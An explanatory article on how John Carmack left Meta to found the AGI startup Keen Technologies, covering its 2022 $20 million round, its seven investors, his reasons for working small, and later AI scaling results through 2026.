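# The founding of Keen Technologies in 2022 and its $20 million funding round

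## How Carmack moved from Meta to artificial general intelligence, 2019 to 2022

The programmer John Carmack moved from Meta, the owner of Facebook, to artificial general intelligence (AGI) over a little more than three years. AGI means an AI system that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can. Carmack stopped being a full-time executive in November 2019. In August 2022, while still working part time for Meta as an adviser on virtual reality (VR), he announced a $20 million funding round for Keen Technologies, a small company in the Dallas area that he had set up to build AGI. He gave up the Meta post in December 2022.

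Carmack co-founded the video game company id Software in 1991 and was the lead programmer of Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake, which brought fast three-dimensional graphics to home computers. From 2000 to 2013 he ran Armadillo Aerospace, a rocket company that hoped to carry tourists on suborbital flights. In 2013 he joined the headset startup Oculus VR as chief technology officer (CTO), and Facebook bought Oculus for $2 billion the next year. In an early 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he called AGI the fourth major phase of his career.

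Carmack envisions a mundane use for AGI. Customers would rent "universal remote" workers from a data center, as they rent computing power now, and the workers could do any job that a person does through a computer. He gave Dallas Innovates the example of a manager who orders five Franks and ten Amys for the day and assigns them to jobs.

Carmack watches for a much earlier milestone, which he calls "signs of life". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, he compared a system at that stage to a toddler with a learning disability. It could take an interest in a television show or a video game and be taught in a roughly human way. Such a system would have little economic value, but Carmack thinks it would be decisive because engineers and developmental psychologists could teach it in ways that are impossible with a child. They could return it to an earlier state after a bad lesson, or run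 two curricula side by side and keep the better one.

Around 2019, Carmack put the chance of seeing "signs of life" of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at 50%. By August 2022 his estimate was 55% to 60%, and in early 2023 he told Dallas Innovates it was 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. These forecasts are hard to test. In the same interview, he described signs of life as a being that most people would recognize as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a level with humans, a much higher standard than the abilities of a toddler who cannot multiply.

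### The OpenAI pitch and the reading list

Carmack came to modern AI late. He had read some of the classic AI books as a teenager, but was busy with games, rockets and headsets while machine learning took off. When Fridman first invited him onto the podcast, about four years before the 2022 recording, Carmack replied that he knew nothing about modern AI.

Carmack was drawn to machine learning by the field's run of results in the 2010s and a wish to find out how much of the excitement was hype. About four years before the Dallas Innovates interview, so around the start of 2019, he went about this in his usual way, taking a computer and a stack of reference material on a week-long retreat and reimplementing the fundamentals of the field himself. In his early exercises, he wrote neural networks from scratch in the programming language C to understand backpropagation at the lowest level. Backpropagation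 calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, and training then uses the result to adjust the connections. He wanted to know enough to hold a serious conversation with a researcher.

Sam Altman of OpenAI invited Carmack to YC 120, a weekend gathering of 120 people. Carmack, who describes himself as a hermit and usually avoids such events, went and found that Altman had arranged for Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also of OpenAI, to pitch him a job. Carmack gives no date, but Altman (2019), in *YC 120*, announced the gathering for April 26 to 28, 2019, in Colorado. Carmack understood that OpenAI wanted him largely for systems optimization, which means getting more speed out of hardware, and not for expertise in AI, of which he had little. He did not take the job, but he later said the offer planted the seed, since the leaders of the field apparently thought he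 could be useful in it.

Carmack asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list and got about 40 research papers. According to Carmack, Sutskever told him that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered. In an account on the podcast some months before he gave that figure, Carmack said 80% and described a binder. He read the papers several times with a highlighter, then began running his own experiments.

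The list has since become fairly well known. Manning's *What Did Ilya See?*, a chapter from a book about the list, notes that Sutskever never officially published it. Turing Post reprints a February 2023 tweet in which Carmack said he had expected Sutskever to publish it by then, along with a version that an OpenAI researcher claimed to have compiled. That version has 27 entries, not 40, so it is incomplete at best. It is also unclear when Carmack did the reading. He tells the story as though he did it before he changed jobs in November 2019, but in the tweet he wondered what Sutskever would add "from the last three years", which points to early 2020. Turing Post also gives 2020. If the later date is right, he did much of the reading after he had committed himself to AGI.

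### Fission or AGI

The only alternative to AGI that Carmack seriously considered was cheap nuclear fission. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the physics is old and the fuel is cheap, with refined uranium accounting, by his estimate, for a couple of percent of the cost of electricity. A reactor could therefore be a fifth as efficient as current ones and still be profitable if the rest of the plant cost much less to build. He thought nuclear power was where aerospace had been before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and that a company the size of the early SpaceX could show how to make it cheaper.

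But a reactor company would need decent-sized teams, coordination between departments and some politics, none of which Carmack loves. He thought one person might be able to build AGI. He expected the program to take tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions for a web browser, and he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. If he was right, perhaps no individual had ever had more leverage.

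He gave the same reason in 2019, when he wrote that fission "wouldn't have been as suitable for that style of work", meaning research from home. So he wanted to work nearly alone from the start, and this helped him choose the problem. It is hard to tell whether this preference came before or after his belief that one person could write the code for AGI. In Kushner's later interview, *Masters of Disruption*, Carmack said, "With AI, I'm looking for that clever hack."

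### From full time to one day a week

Carmack's five-year contract from Facebook's purchase of Oculus also ended in 2019, at a time when he disagreed with the company's major strategic decisions. He told Dallas Innovates that he thought it was spending large fractions of its VR money poorly. In a video for an award he received the week he changed jobs, he said he had not been satisfied with the pace of progress in VR, according to a Verge report excerpted in Slashdot's *John Carmack Stepping Down As CTO of Oculus To Work On AI* (2019).

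In mid-November 2019, Carmack announced on Facebook that he would become "Consulting CTO" at Oculus, keeping a voice in development but giving it only "a modest slice" of his time. He wrote that in games, rockets and VR he had always had at least a vague "line of sight" to the solution, and that he wanted to try a problem where he had none before he got too old. UploadVR's *John Carmack Transitions To 'Consulting' Technical Role For Facebook's Oculus* has the full text.

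Carmack justified the choice with "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic". In that philosophical thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You hardly believe him, but if the reward is large enough, even a minute chance of receiving it has an expected value greater than the wallet's, so by that calculation you should hand it over. Philosophers mostly use the story to warn against this reasoning, but Carmack used it, half joking, as a reason to go ahead. The comparison is inexact because he rated his own chance of making a difference as "non-negligible" rather than minute.

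In 2019, Carmack said he would pursue artificial general intelligence privately at home, "Victorian Gentleman Scientist" style, and recruit his son to help. He did not mention Keen Technologies, and the company and its investors became publicly known only in August 2022. The Block's *Meta loses virtual reality virtuoso John Carmack* (2022) mistakenly describes him as cutting his role in 2019 to spend more time on that startup.

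Carmack's gentleman-scientist period lasted most of three years. He paid for the work himself, and said he could have spent a million dollars a year on it for the rest of his life without noticing. He was surprised that a dozen other rich technical people weren't doing the same. He had expected to write low-level code to get the most out of the hardware, but about nine-tenths of his work was starting four copies of an experiment with different hyperparameters (settings the programmer fixes before training begins) and checking the results.

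He also found himself drifting from one interesting thing to another instead of concentrating on the problem. He had an account with Google's cloud service for renting GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs, but he hardly ever used it and had no good reason not to. So he bought a DGX Station, a desk-side AI computer, for a quarter of a million dollars, expecting to feel guilty whenever its fans were silent. He says that this worked and that he ran many more experiments.

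Carmack officially owed Meta one day a week, but in practice he looked in every day to read the internal message groups, test things and answer colleagues. In August 2022 he tweeted, in a thread that Virtual Uncle quotes, that he now put his Meta laptop in the garage at the end of his VR day to stop this.

He said at the same time that he would go on consulting for Meta with about 20% of his time, or one day in five, the same as before. That month he became more determined to keep to that limit, and he took outside money for Keen partly to hold himself to it. Carmack said in August 2022 that he had been on one day a week for a couple of years, although almost three had passed since the 2019 post. He may have been rounding, or the "modest slice" may have been more than a day a week at first.

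Meanwhile, Carmack's disagreements with Meta's leadership had become public. At the company's Connect conference in October 2021, Mark Zuckerberg presented his plan for the "metaverse", a shared virtual world where people would meet as avatars. Carmack also spoke, and Meyer (2021) found him much less optimistic. He warned that the company could spend years and assign thousands of people to the effort, yet produce things that contributed little to how people used their headsets. Ten months later, he told Fridman that the $10 billion loss at Meta's virtual and augmented reality division made him sick to his stomach. Engadget's *John Carmack leaves Meta with a memo criticizing the company's efficiency* repeated the remark when he left.

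### The resignation of December 2022

Carmack resigned from Meta on Friday, December 16, 2022, when he was its executive consultant for VR. Some accounts wrongly date his departure to December 2021. The Associated Press (2022) reported the 2022 resignation that weekend, and Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), which announced a later partnership with Keen, also gives December 2022. Earlier in the week he resigned, he had testified in a trial over the US Federal Trade Commission's attempt to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a VR fitness app, but his public explanation did not connect his resignation to his testimony.

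Business Insider obtained his internal farewell post and published parts of it. Carmack, annoyed at the selection, then posted the full text on Facebook, and UploadVR's *John Carmack 'Wearied Of The Fight' As He Exits Meta* reprints it. He began with praise, saying that the Quest 2 headset was almost exactly what he had wanted from the beginning and that millions of people were getting value from it. He then complained that Meta had "a ridiculous amount of people and resources" but squandered them, so that the organization ran at "half the effectiveness that would make me happy".

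When Carmack wrote in the memo of the pain of "seeing a 5% GPU utilization number in production", he was using a figure of speech, not reporting how busy Meta's graphics chips were. He later added a note to say that he had been "overly poetic". He meant that watching the organization work felt to him, after a life spent on optimization, like seeing a terrible number in a profiling tool (software that shows where a program wastes its time). The "half" was his estimate, not a measurement, of how far Meta fell short of what would satisfy him, and he allowed that some colleagues would think the company was doing fine.

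Carmack had a voice at the highest levels but evidently was not persuasive enough. Many of the things he complained about went his way after a year or two, as evidence piled up, but he had never managed to stop a bad idea before it did damage, or to set a direction that a team kept to. He called part of this "self-inflicted". After Facebook bought Oculus, he could have moved to Menlo Park, where the company has its headquarters, and fought successive generations of managers. He stayed away because he was busy programming and assumed he would hate the fight, be bad at it and probably lose.

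Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer and the head of its VR division, replied in a tweet the same day. He wrote that it was impossible to overstate Carmack's impact on the company's work and on the industry, praised his "relentless focus on creating value for people", thanked him and signed off with "see you in VR". He did not address the criticism. When Mollman (2022) asked Meta for comment for *Tech titan John Carmack leaves Meta as doubts swirl*, the company pointed to Bosworth's tweet. It gave the Associated Press the same response.

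Carmack added on Twitter that he had always been frustrated with how Facebook got things done, and that the "notable gap" between him and Zuckerberg on strategy would make it extra frustrating to keep arguing from the inside. He ended the thread, which Gameranx quotes, by saying he was now "all in on building AGI at Keen Technologies".

Carmack gave two reasons for leaving in his memo, writing, "I wearied of the fight and have my own startup to run". Almost all of the memo is about his frustration with Meta, but this is weak evidence that frustration mattered more, because he was writing to Meta's employees, who had little use for an account of Keen.

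Carmack's frustration does not easily explain why he left when he did. He had been unhappy since at least 2019, and in August 2022, a few days after he called the division's losses sickening, he still planned to stay. In the Twitter thread he said that 2022 had been a bad year, in which the value Meta delivered had begun to fall after rising in 2021, but he thought the trend had just edged back up when he left.

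The startup alone does not explain his departure from Meta either. The founder of a tiny company can manage one day a week at another job, and four months earlier Carmack had planned to do exactly that. But once he had investors, he owed them the time he was spending at Meta on arguments he expected to lose. The evidence is too thin even for a guess, but his two steps away from Meta do look alike. In both 2019 and 2022 he had already been frustrated for some time, and he moved when his other commitments changed, first when the Oculus contract ended and then when he took investors' money.

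## The $20 million round: who invested and why Carmack took the money

Carmack signed the term sheet for Keen's first outside money in July 2022 or the first days of August. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal between investors and a company before lawyers write the final contracts. On an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast published on August 4, he said he had signed it "just this week". In the same conversation, he said he had heard that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had left Tesla. Karpathy announced his departure in mid-July, so Carmack probably signed within the three weeks before the episode came out.

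Carmack announced the round on Twitter on Friday, August 19, with a clip from the interview. Mejia pointed out in *John Carmack's Keen Technologies AGI company raises $20 million of funding* that it was the weekend of QuakeCon, the yearly convention for fans of id Software's games. Those fans would have recognized the company's name. Carmack chose it partly after Commander Keen, his first video game collaboration, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*. Nobody has said what day the money changed hands.

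### The seven investors

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually puts in the largest amount, and the others then join on those terms. The full list has seven names:

- Nat Friedman (lead), chief executive until 2021 of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code.
- Daniel Gross (lead), co-founder of Cue, a search startup that Apple bought in 2013.
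- Patrick Collison, co-founder and chief executive of the payments company Stripe.
- Tobi Lütke, co-founder and chief executive of Shopify, which sells software for running online stores.
- Jim Keller, a chip designer who worked on processors at AMD, Apple and Tesla.
- Sequoia Capital, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm.
- Capital Factory, a venture capital firm and startup accelerator in Austin, Texas.

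Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) confuses the investor Nat Friedman with the podcaster Lex Fridman, attributing parts of the podcast interview to "Friedman". It is still a useful early account because it quotes Carmack's tweets at some length. It lists everyone above except Keller, whom Amii, a Canadian AI institute, included when it announced a research partnership with Keen in September 2023. Carmack supplied a quotation for that announcement, so someone at Keen presumably saw the list but didn't proofread it carefully, since it misspells Daniel Gross's first name as "Danial" and Patrick Collison's surname as "Collision".

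Amii also wrote that all seven investors had led the round. This is almost certainly loose wording, since a deal with seven leads and no followers would be very odd. The Decoder's *John Carmack's general artificial intelligence startup gets 20 million* agrees with the August 2022 Dallas Innovates story that Friedman and Gross were the leads. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* repeats the seven-leads claim, but it copies Amii's wording, including the spelling "Danial", so it adds no independent support. The *Keen Technologies* entry in the investment database Preqin credits the whole $20 million to Sequoia and Capital Factory, perhaps because individuals are harder for databases to track.

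Both lead investors joined Meta, the company Carmack had left, in 2025. TBPN Digest's *Nat Friedman officially joins Meta to build AI products* (2025) reported Friedman's arrival that July, and TBPN Digest's *Meta restructures AI under Alex Wang* (2025) included Gross in its account of Meta's AI reorganization in August.

### The terms and the founding date

Neither Carmack nor his investors have published the valuation, so nobody outside the deal knows what share of Keen the $20 million bought. At a hypothetical valuation of $100 million, including the new money, the investors would have received a fifth of the company, and at $400 million they would have received a twentieth. Outsiders have little basis for an estimate because Keen had a famous founder but no product.

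It is also unknown how the seven divided the $20 million, whether any of them got a board seat, and what kind of security they bought. Investors who sign a term sheet often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founder gets anything if the company is sold. Keen's investors may instead have bought a contract that turns into shares at a later round, which would have let everyone put off valuing the company.

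It is also unclear whether Friedman and Gross invested their own money or a fund's. Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* that in 2025 Meta was in advanced talks to hire both men and buy out part of their venture fund. If that fund held their Keen shares, a completed deal could have given Meta a small indirect interest in the startup Carmack had left Meta for, but no public document places the shares in the fund.

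Some of this information would be in a securities filing. A US company that raises money privately usually files a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the date of that sale, the amount, and the names of the directors and executives, but not the valuation or what each investor paid. No Form D for Keen has been found. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a company can file under a legal name that differs from its public one. Some startups also rely on an exemption that doesn't require the form.

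No incorporation record has turned up, so the founding date is not certain. Reference entries give 2022, and the best source for that year is Carmack's biography in the Amii announcement, which he or his staff probably supplied or approved. Preqin also gives 2022, but it may have based the date on news of the funding.

Carmack already thought of himself as having a company before the announcement, since he spoke of "my company" when he told Fridman about the term sheet. He could have registered it that same month, or a year or two earlier to hold equipment and pay bills during his gentleman-scientist period. 2022 is therefore a safe date for when Keen became a funded business with a public name, and a plausible but unproven date for its incorporation.

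### Other people's money

Carmack sold part of Keen to investors even though, as he tweeted, "I could write a $20M check myself". He explained that having other people's money at stake gave him "a greater sense of discipline and determination", and he called the round a "focusing effort".

Economists call this a commitment device: an arrangement a person makes in advance so that slacking or drifting later has bad consequences. Carmack's was a response to the drifting of his self-funded years, when no experiment had to work by a particular date. He told Fridman that being wealthy enough to "meander" was both a freedom and a drawback.

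Carmack also said he has "an overactive sense of responsibility about other people's money". He gave Oculus as an example, saying that much of his passionate arguing inside Meta came from not wanting the money spent on buying the company to have been wasted. He expected to feel that he was failing Keen's investors if he spent even an afternoon on an interesting side question, so he predicted that their money would be "a huge forcing function" for staying on the problem.

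Carmack had already tried the idea on a small scale with his $250,000 DGX Station. He could have sold the computer or let it sit idle, and he would have disappointed only himself. The round was 80 times as large and, more importantly, it involved seven investors, who were harder to ignore.

Carmack traced his worry about commitment to Armadillo Aerospace. He told Dallas Innovates that he had tried to "parallel-track" rockets with his software work. He had known Elon Musk since the early days of SpaceX, when Musk and his chief propulsion engineer visited Carmack's shop in Garland, near Dallas. He credited Musk with teaching him that a founder has to be "all-in". Carmack was proud of some of what Armadillo achieved, including early vertical landings of the kind SpaceX later developed, but he concluded he hadn't been all-in enough.

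This lesson fits the round imperfectly. Carmack said Armadillo's problem was divided time, and outside money doesn't fix that unless the founder gives something else up. When he announced the round, he still planned to keep working one day a week at Meta. A rich founder can also commit himself by risking so much of his own money that failure would really hurt, as Musk did when he put a large part of his fortune into SpaceX. Carmack said that he could afford the bet and would not end up destitute, so funding Keen himself would not have put him at that kind of risk.

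### What the investors could enforce

Economists usually expect a founder to try a little less hard with outside money. If Carmack had put up the $20 million himself, he would have lost it if Keen failed. With investors, he loses none of that money if Keen fails, and he gives up a share of the gains if it succeeds. His argument therefore works only if his sense of duty to his investors outweighs the weaker financial incentive, which it may well do for someone as rich as he is.

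If Carmack drifted anyway, the investors could do very little about it. He said they had "all had the conversation" that Keen was "a low probability long term bet" with unknown obstacles. Keen had no product deadline or sales target to miss. Ordinary investor rights, such as a veto over selling the company or regular access to its accounts, protect against a founder who misuses the money, but not against one who spends six months on an interesting dead end that can look just like productive research.

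Investors' contracts can also require a founder to work full time, or to earn his own shares gradually so that he forfeits some if he leaves early. It is unknown whether Keen's did either, but a strict full-time clause is unlikely, since Carmack kept working for Meta for four months after the announcement. Investors normally have the most influence when a startup needs another round, because it must show them progress or close when its money runs out, but they have less influence over a founder who can fund the company himself.

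So the enforcement is almost entirely up to Carmack. Because the investors expected failure from the start, they couldn't judge from a failure how hard he had tried, but he would know. The device can still work if his description of himself is accurate. His record at Oculus is mixed. His sense of responsibility for the money kept him arguing for years, but it did not stop him from stepping back in 2019. At Meta, though, he could tell himself that the waste was the fault of the people who controlled the spending, an excuse he doesn't have at Keen.

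Carmack also tweeted that he had talked about taking outside money for a while and was glad that Friedman "pushed me on it". He may well have needed the push, and nothing suggests that he regretted it. But Friedman wanted to invest, so he had an obvious interest in persuading Carmack, who was already wealthy, that outside money would be good for him. Carmack could have sincerely believed the self-discipline argument and still have found it more convincing because Friedman encouraged him.

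### Why the investors accepted

Only Capital Factory has explained its decision in any detail. Bryan Chambers, its president and co-founder, told Dallas Innovates that the firm had followed Carmack since 2019, when he announced his interest in AGI. Chambers said that with "an iconic technologist", "it's shots on goal that matter". In sports like hockey, most shots miss, so teams need to take many of them. A venture fund can work the same way, since one enormous success can pay for dozens of companies that return nothing.

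Chambers described bets like this as "total moonshot" investments and called Carmack one of the foremost thinkers of the time. He argued that outliers like Carmack can create extraordinary value at any stage of their work, and that if Keen built AGI, its backers would own part of one of the most valuable companies in history. He offered no view on whether Carmack's technical approach was right. He was betting on Carmack himself and the size of the potential return, which is a coherent position for an investor who expects most such bets to fail.

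Chambers also said that any progress Keen made would add to other people's attempts and to the AI community in general. That may be true, but it is a weaker reason to invest, because shareholders do not get paid when a competitor builds on their company's ideas. It is a reason to be glad that somebody funded Keen, and perhaps some consolation for investors if they lose their money.

Friedman, Gross, Collison, Lütke and Keller give no comparable explanation in the published accounts of the round. Sequoia has said almost nothing about Keen either. Its page *Sonya Huang*, a profile of the partner who handles the investment, still listed Keen as a current company in August 2026 and described it only as "John Carmack's AGI effort". The page lists the stage of Sequoia's first investment as "Pre-Seed/Seed", the earliest it uses, but omits the year, which it gives for every other company listed.

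Huang writes there, in general terms, that "small teams armed with racks of compute" can advance the frontier, and that systems which learn continuously will surpass those that do not. Both ideas fit Carmack's plan to build a continuously learning system with very few people. But she wrote this years after the round, and her examples of such teams are Ineffable Intelligence and Standard Intelligence, which Sequoia first backed in 2026. Her list also includes Anthropic, added in 2026, and OpenAI, in which Sequoia first invested in 2021. Sequoia had therefore already invested in a company pursuing AGI by a very different route when it backed Keen, so it could take the risk of being wrong about Keen.

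## Why Carmack chose to stay small and independent

Carmack did not join OpenAI, which had tried to hire him, or use his name to try to raise far more than $20 million. He admired the large laboratories and told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to feel confident of reaching AGI before them, but he gave four reasons for working with few people and little money. Someone could accept one reason without the others, and a couple of them are in tension.

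### A random test point

In 2022 OpenAI released an image generator, then Google released one, then Facebook. Carmack found this "almost bizarre". He thought the large labs could reproduce each other's work within a month or two because they hire from the same pool of academic researchers, who all talk to each other. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he added that people who learn a subject the same way end up thinking about it in similar ways.

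Carmack used an analogy from machine learning to explain what he could add. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the network's settings in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It can stop at settings that work better than any similar ones, even though very different settings may work better still. Researchers therefore start from random settings, and sometimes train several networks from different starting points. Nobody knew whether the industry was pursuing the right approach to AGI, so Carmack offered himself as "one of these random test points" somewhere else.

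Carmack suspected that researchers in the 1970s, 80s and 90s had dropped good ideas because they could only try them with a dozen artificial neurons on one-megahertz computers. He bet that the missing steps to AGI would turn out to be in existing papers.

The labs may copy each other because their methods work, and an approach chosen at random is nearly always worse than one that many clever people have settled on. Carmack partly agreed. He said that the industry's direction was leading to "fabulous places" and that the tools of deep learning would almost certainly carry the field to AGI, so he was not proposing a completely different approach. His background in systems engineering was unusual, but his path into AI was less so, since he had learned the subject from a reading list by OpenAI's chief scientist.

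Carmack's better defense is that one more researcher at OpenAI adds little to work many people are already doing, while the field can use a few people exploring other approaches, even if each will probably fail. That is a good reason for the field to want companies like Keen, but only indirectly a reason to invest in one. Such researchers are also less scarce than they were. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) names Yann LeCun, who has bet $1 billion on an alternative to bigger chatbots, and David Silver of AlphaGo. Sutton himself, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from rewards), left Keen in July 2026 to start a company called Oak Lab.

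### A program one person could write

Carmack believes one person could write the code for AGI, partly because the human genome is small. He told Dallas Innovates that all of a person's DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and that the part that specifies the brain is perhaps 40 megabytes and "not tightly coded". Since those instructions are enough to grow a brain, the design of a general intelligence must fit in a fairly small file.

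The gigabyte figure is right. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four and so takes two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes. But at 40 bytes a line, 40 megabytes is a million lines of code, not tens of thousands. A program of 30,000 lines would take only 1.2 megabytes, so Carmack has to assume that about 97% of the brain's share of the genome is redundant or unrelated to intelligence. It may be, since the brain also controls breathing and digestion, and evolution doesn't remove all redundancy. Still, the genome only sets an upper limit of about a million lines, which is a lot for one programmer to write.

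A genome is also an incomplete program, because a cell needs machinery inherited from another cell to read it, and the resulting brain spends years learning from the world. Carmack can accept this, because he expected his own program to run on top of large existing software frameworks and to need a lifetime of experience. He pointed out that the core logic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, takes only thousands of lines on top of such frameworks. These programs are better evidence than the genome because they are software that people have written.

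The more serious problem is that a short program can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human brain. OpenAI could write the core of GPT-3 in a few thousand lines, but it needed a team and a great deal of computing power to discover that those lines were worth running. So even if Carmack is right that the program is short enough for one person to write, one person may not be able to discover it. That depends on his estimate that about six insights are missing, which is speculative because he didn't know what they were. He also allowed that "the smart money" was still on a team.

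### The first off-ramp

Carmack compared commercial products to off-ramps on a highway. He thought a company that could revolutionize some industry with the AI it already had would be tempted to take the first billion-dollar exit, and everyone would stop looking further ahead. He therefore described Keen as having "zero near-term business opportunities". He had already turned down Brendan Iribe, his former partner at Oculus, who wanted him to help start a company that would use AI to create game content. Carmack thought that company would almost certainly be worth a billion dollars, but he declined because he thought AGI would be worth trillions.

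Carmack thought the labs were a reasonable bet because they could end up with something valuable even if they never reached AGI. Keen's investors gave up that fallback, though Carmack mentioned that he might find "two super-clever things" and then join forces with another company or sell to one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since built businesses selling AI products while continuing their research. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued in 2026 that both companies had found product-market fit, meaning that customers want the product enough to keep paying for it. He pointed to rumors that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter, and to companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on the models. Sales can pay for research long after investors would have lost patience, and customers find faults that a researcher working alone would miss.

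Carmack could answer that these companies have a financial incentive to improve what they already sell. They do, but a system that learned on the job would be worth a great deal to the same customers, so it is not obvious why the labs would neglect it. His argument is stronger for Keen itself, because a handful of people can't support a product and do long-term research at the same time. Carmack had already seen at Armadillo what happened when he divided his attention.

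### Insights before computing power

In early 2023 Carmack said other companies were trying to raise $100 million or $200 million for "a warehouse full of GPUs". He wanted to find the six missing insights before he wasted that kind of money. He thought of AGI as a ten-year task, and $20 million would last that long at $2 million a year. At $10 million a year it would run out in two years, and he would have had to ask investors for a couple of hundred million more, perhaps with little to show them. The slower rate would buy only eight of his desk-side DGX Stations a year, with nothing left for salaries.

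Other AI startups raised much more in 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, announced a $580 million round that April, 29 times the size of Keen's. Adept, which was training models to operate ordinary software, announced $65 million the same month.

Carmack told Fridman that a human-level system would probably need thousands of GPUs and might at first cost $1,000 an hour to run, falling to about $1 over a couple of decades as hardware improved. At that initial price, running it for a year would cost about $8.8 million, so Keen's entire $20 million round would run it for a little over two years, with nothing spent on building it. He planned to work on small systems for several years and then "throw some scale at it", which would require much more money or a partner with a data center.

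This plan fails if some of the insights appear only at scale. *Updates from METR report* (Tom Davidson, 2026) suggests that much progress in AI may depend on algorithms that emerge only with larger training runs. Carmack's enthusiasm for old papers makes the problem worse. If good ideas failed in the 1980s because the computers were too small, a good idea could fail at Keen for the same reason, and Carmack, who prides himself on how quickly he can "bust" his own ideas, might throw it away.

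Carmack's answer is that a modern workstation is so much faster than a one-megahertz computer that far fewer good ideas should fail for lack of speed. The large labs also try ideas on small models before they pay for big ones. How much this helps depends on how large a model the missing ideas need to work, which nobody knew in 2022.

### What a 2% chance is worth

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that if he had "a couple percent chance" of building something worth trillions, it was "not a bad bet". A 2% chance at $1 trillion would have an expected value of $20 billion, a thousand times the $20 million stake. With the same prize, the bet would break even at a 0.002% chance, or one in 50,000.

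The trillion dollars is what AGI would be worth to everyone, and Keen would capture only some of it. Carmack had said that the labs could copy each other's work in a month or two. He also told Fridman that the program would fit on a thumb drive that anyone could steal, although the thief would still need a data center to run it. If Keen captured 1% of the trillion, the expected value would fall to $200 million. If the investors owned a fifth of the company (their real share is unknown), their stake would be worth $40 million. Doubling their $20 million over ten years would return about 7% a year, which is poor for such a risky investment.

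Carmack called AGI "essentially inevitable" and said his talent was for bringing inevitable things forward in time. If AGI would arrive without Keen, the company's contribution to the world is the time it saves. If AGI were worth $50 billion a year, a 2% chance of bringing it forward by one year would be worth $1 billion, not $20 billion. That would still be excellent value for the world, but Keen's investors might receive very little of it.

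Carmack did not derive the 2% from anything. He said of his research that "it might pan out, it probably won't", which is consistent with a 98% chance of failure. He made a more modest claim to investors than a 2% chance of building AGI, telling them there was a non-negligible chance that he would personally work out some of the important pieces. The weakness of the Pascal's Mugging logic he had joked about in 2019 is that a trillion-dollar prize makes almost any probability seem good enough, and the same reasoning would justify backing thousands of other founders. He admitted that this logic was "a bad way for most people to think", though not for someone as rich as he was.

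### How scaling turned out

The labs kept buying computing power without waiting for Carmack's six insights. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's own record of the results, chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. That fits Carmack's belief that the core of AGI would be simple.

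OpenAI measures this process by log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Averaging this over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text gives the score, and a lower score means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

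Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The same post points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training.

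In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the jump: OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up on computing power it already had. If that is right, insights came before scale here too, roughly as Carmack recommended, and the jump is not simply evidence for buying hardware first. But OpenAI had a large staff to produce those insights and the hardware ready to scale them.

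The resulting systems can do much of what Carmack thought was missing in 2022. He complained then that DeepMind's Gato had learned to play many Atari games from other trained systems, each with a reward that a programmer had written by hand. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, measures whether an AI can work out the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% when the testers preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer work similar to what Carmack's universal remote worker would do. OpenAI also announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and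 smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified it.

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that he gave no definition and that no generally accepted test exists. Carmack's 60% forecast for "signs of life" by 2030 has the same problem. It came true early if he meant a system that can learn an unfamiliar video game, but it is still open if he meant a being that goes on learning all its life.

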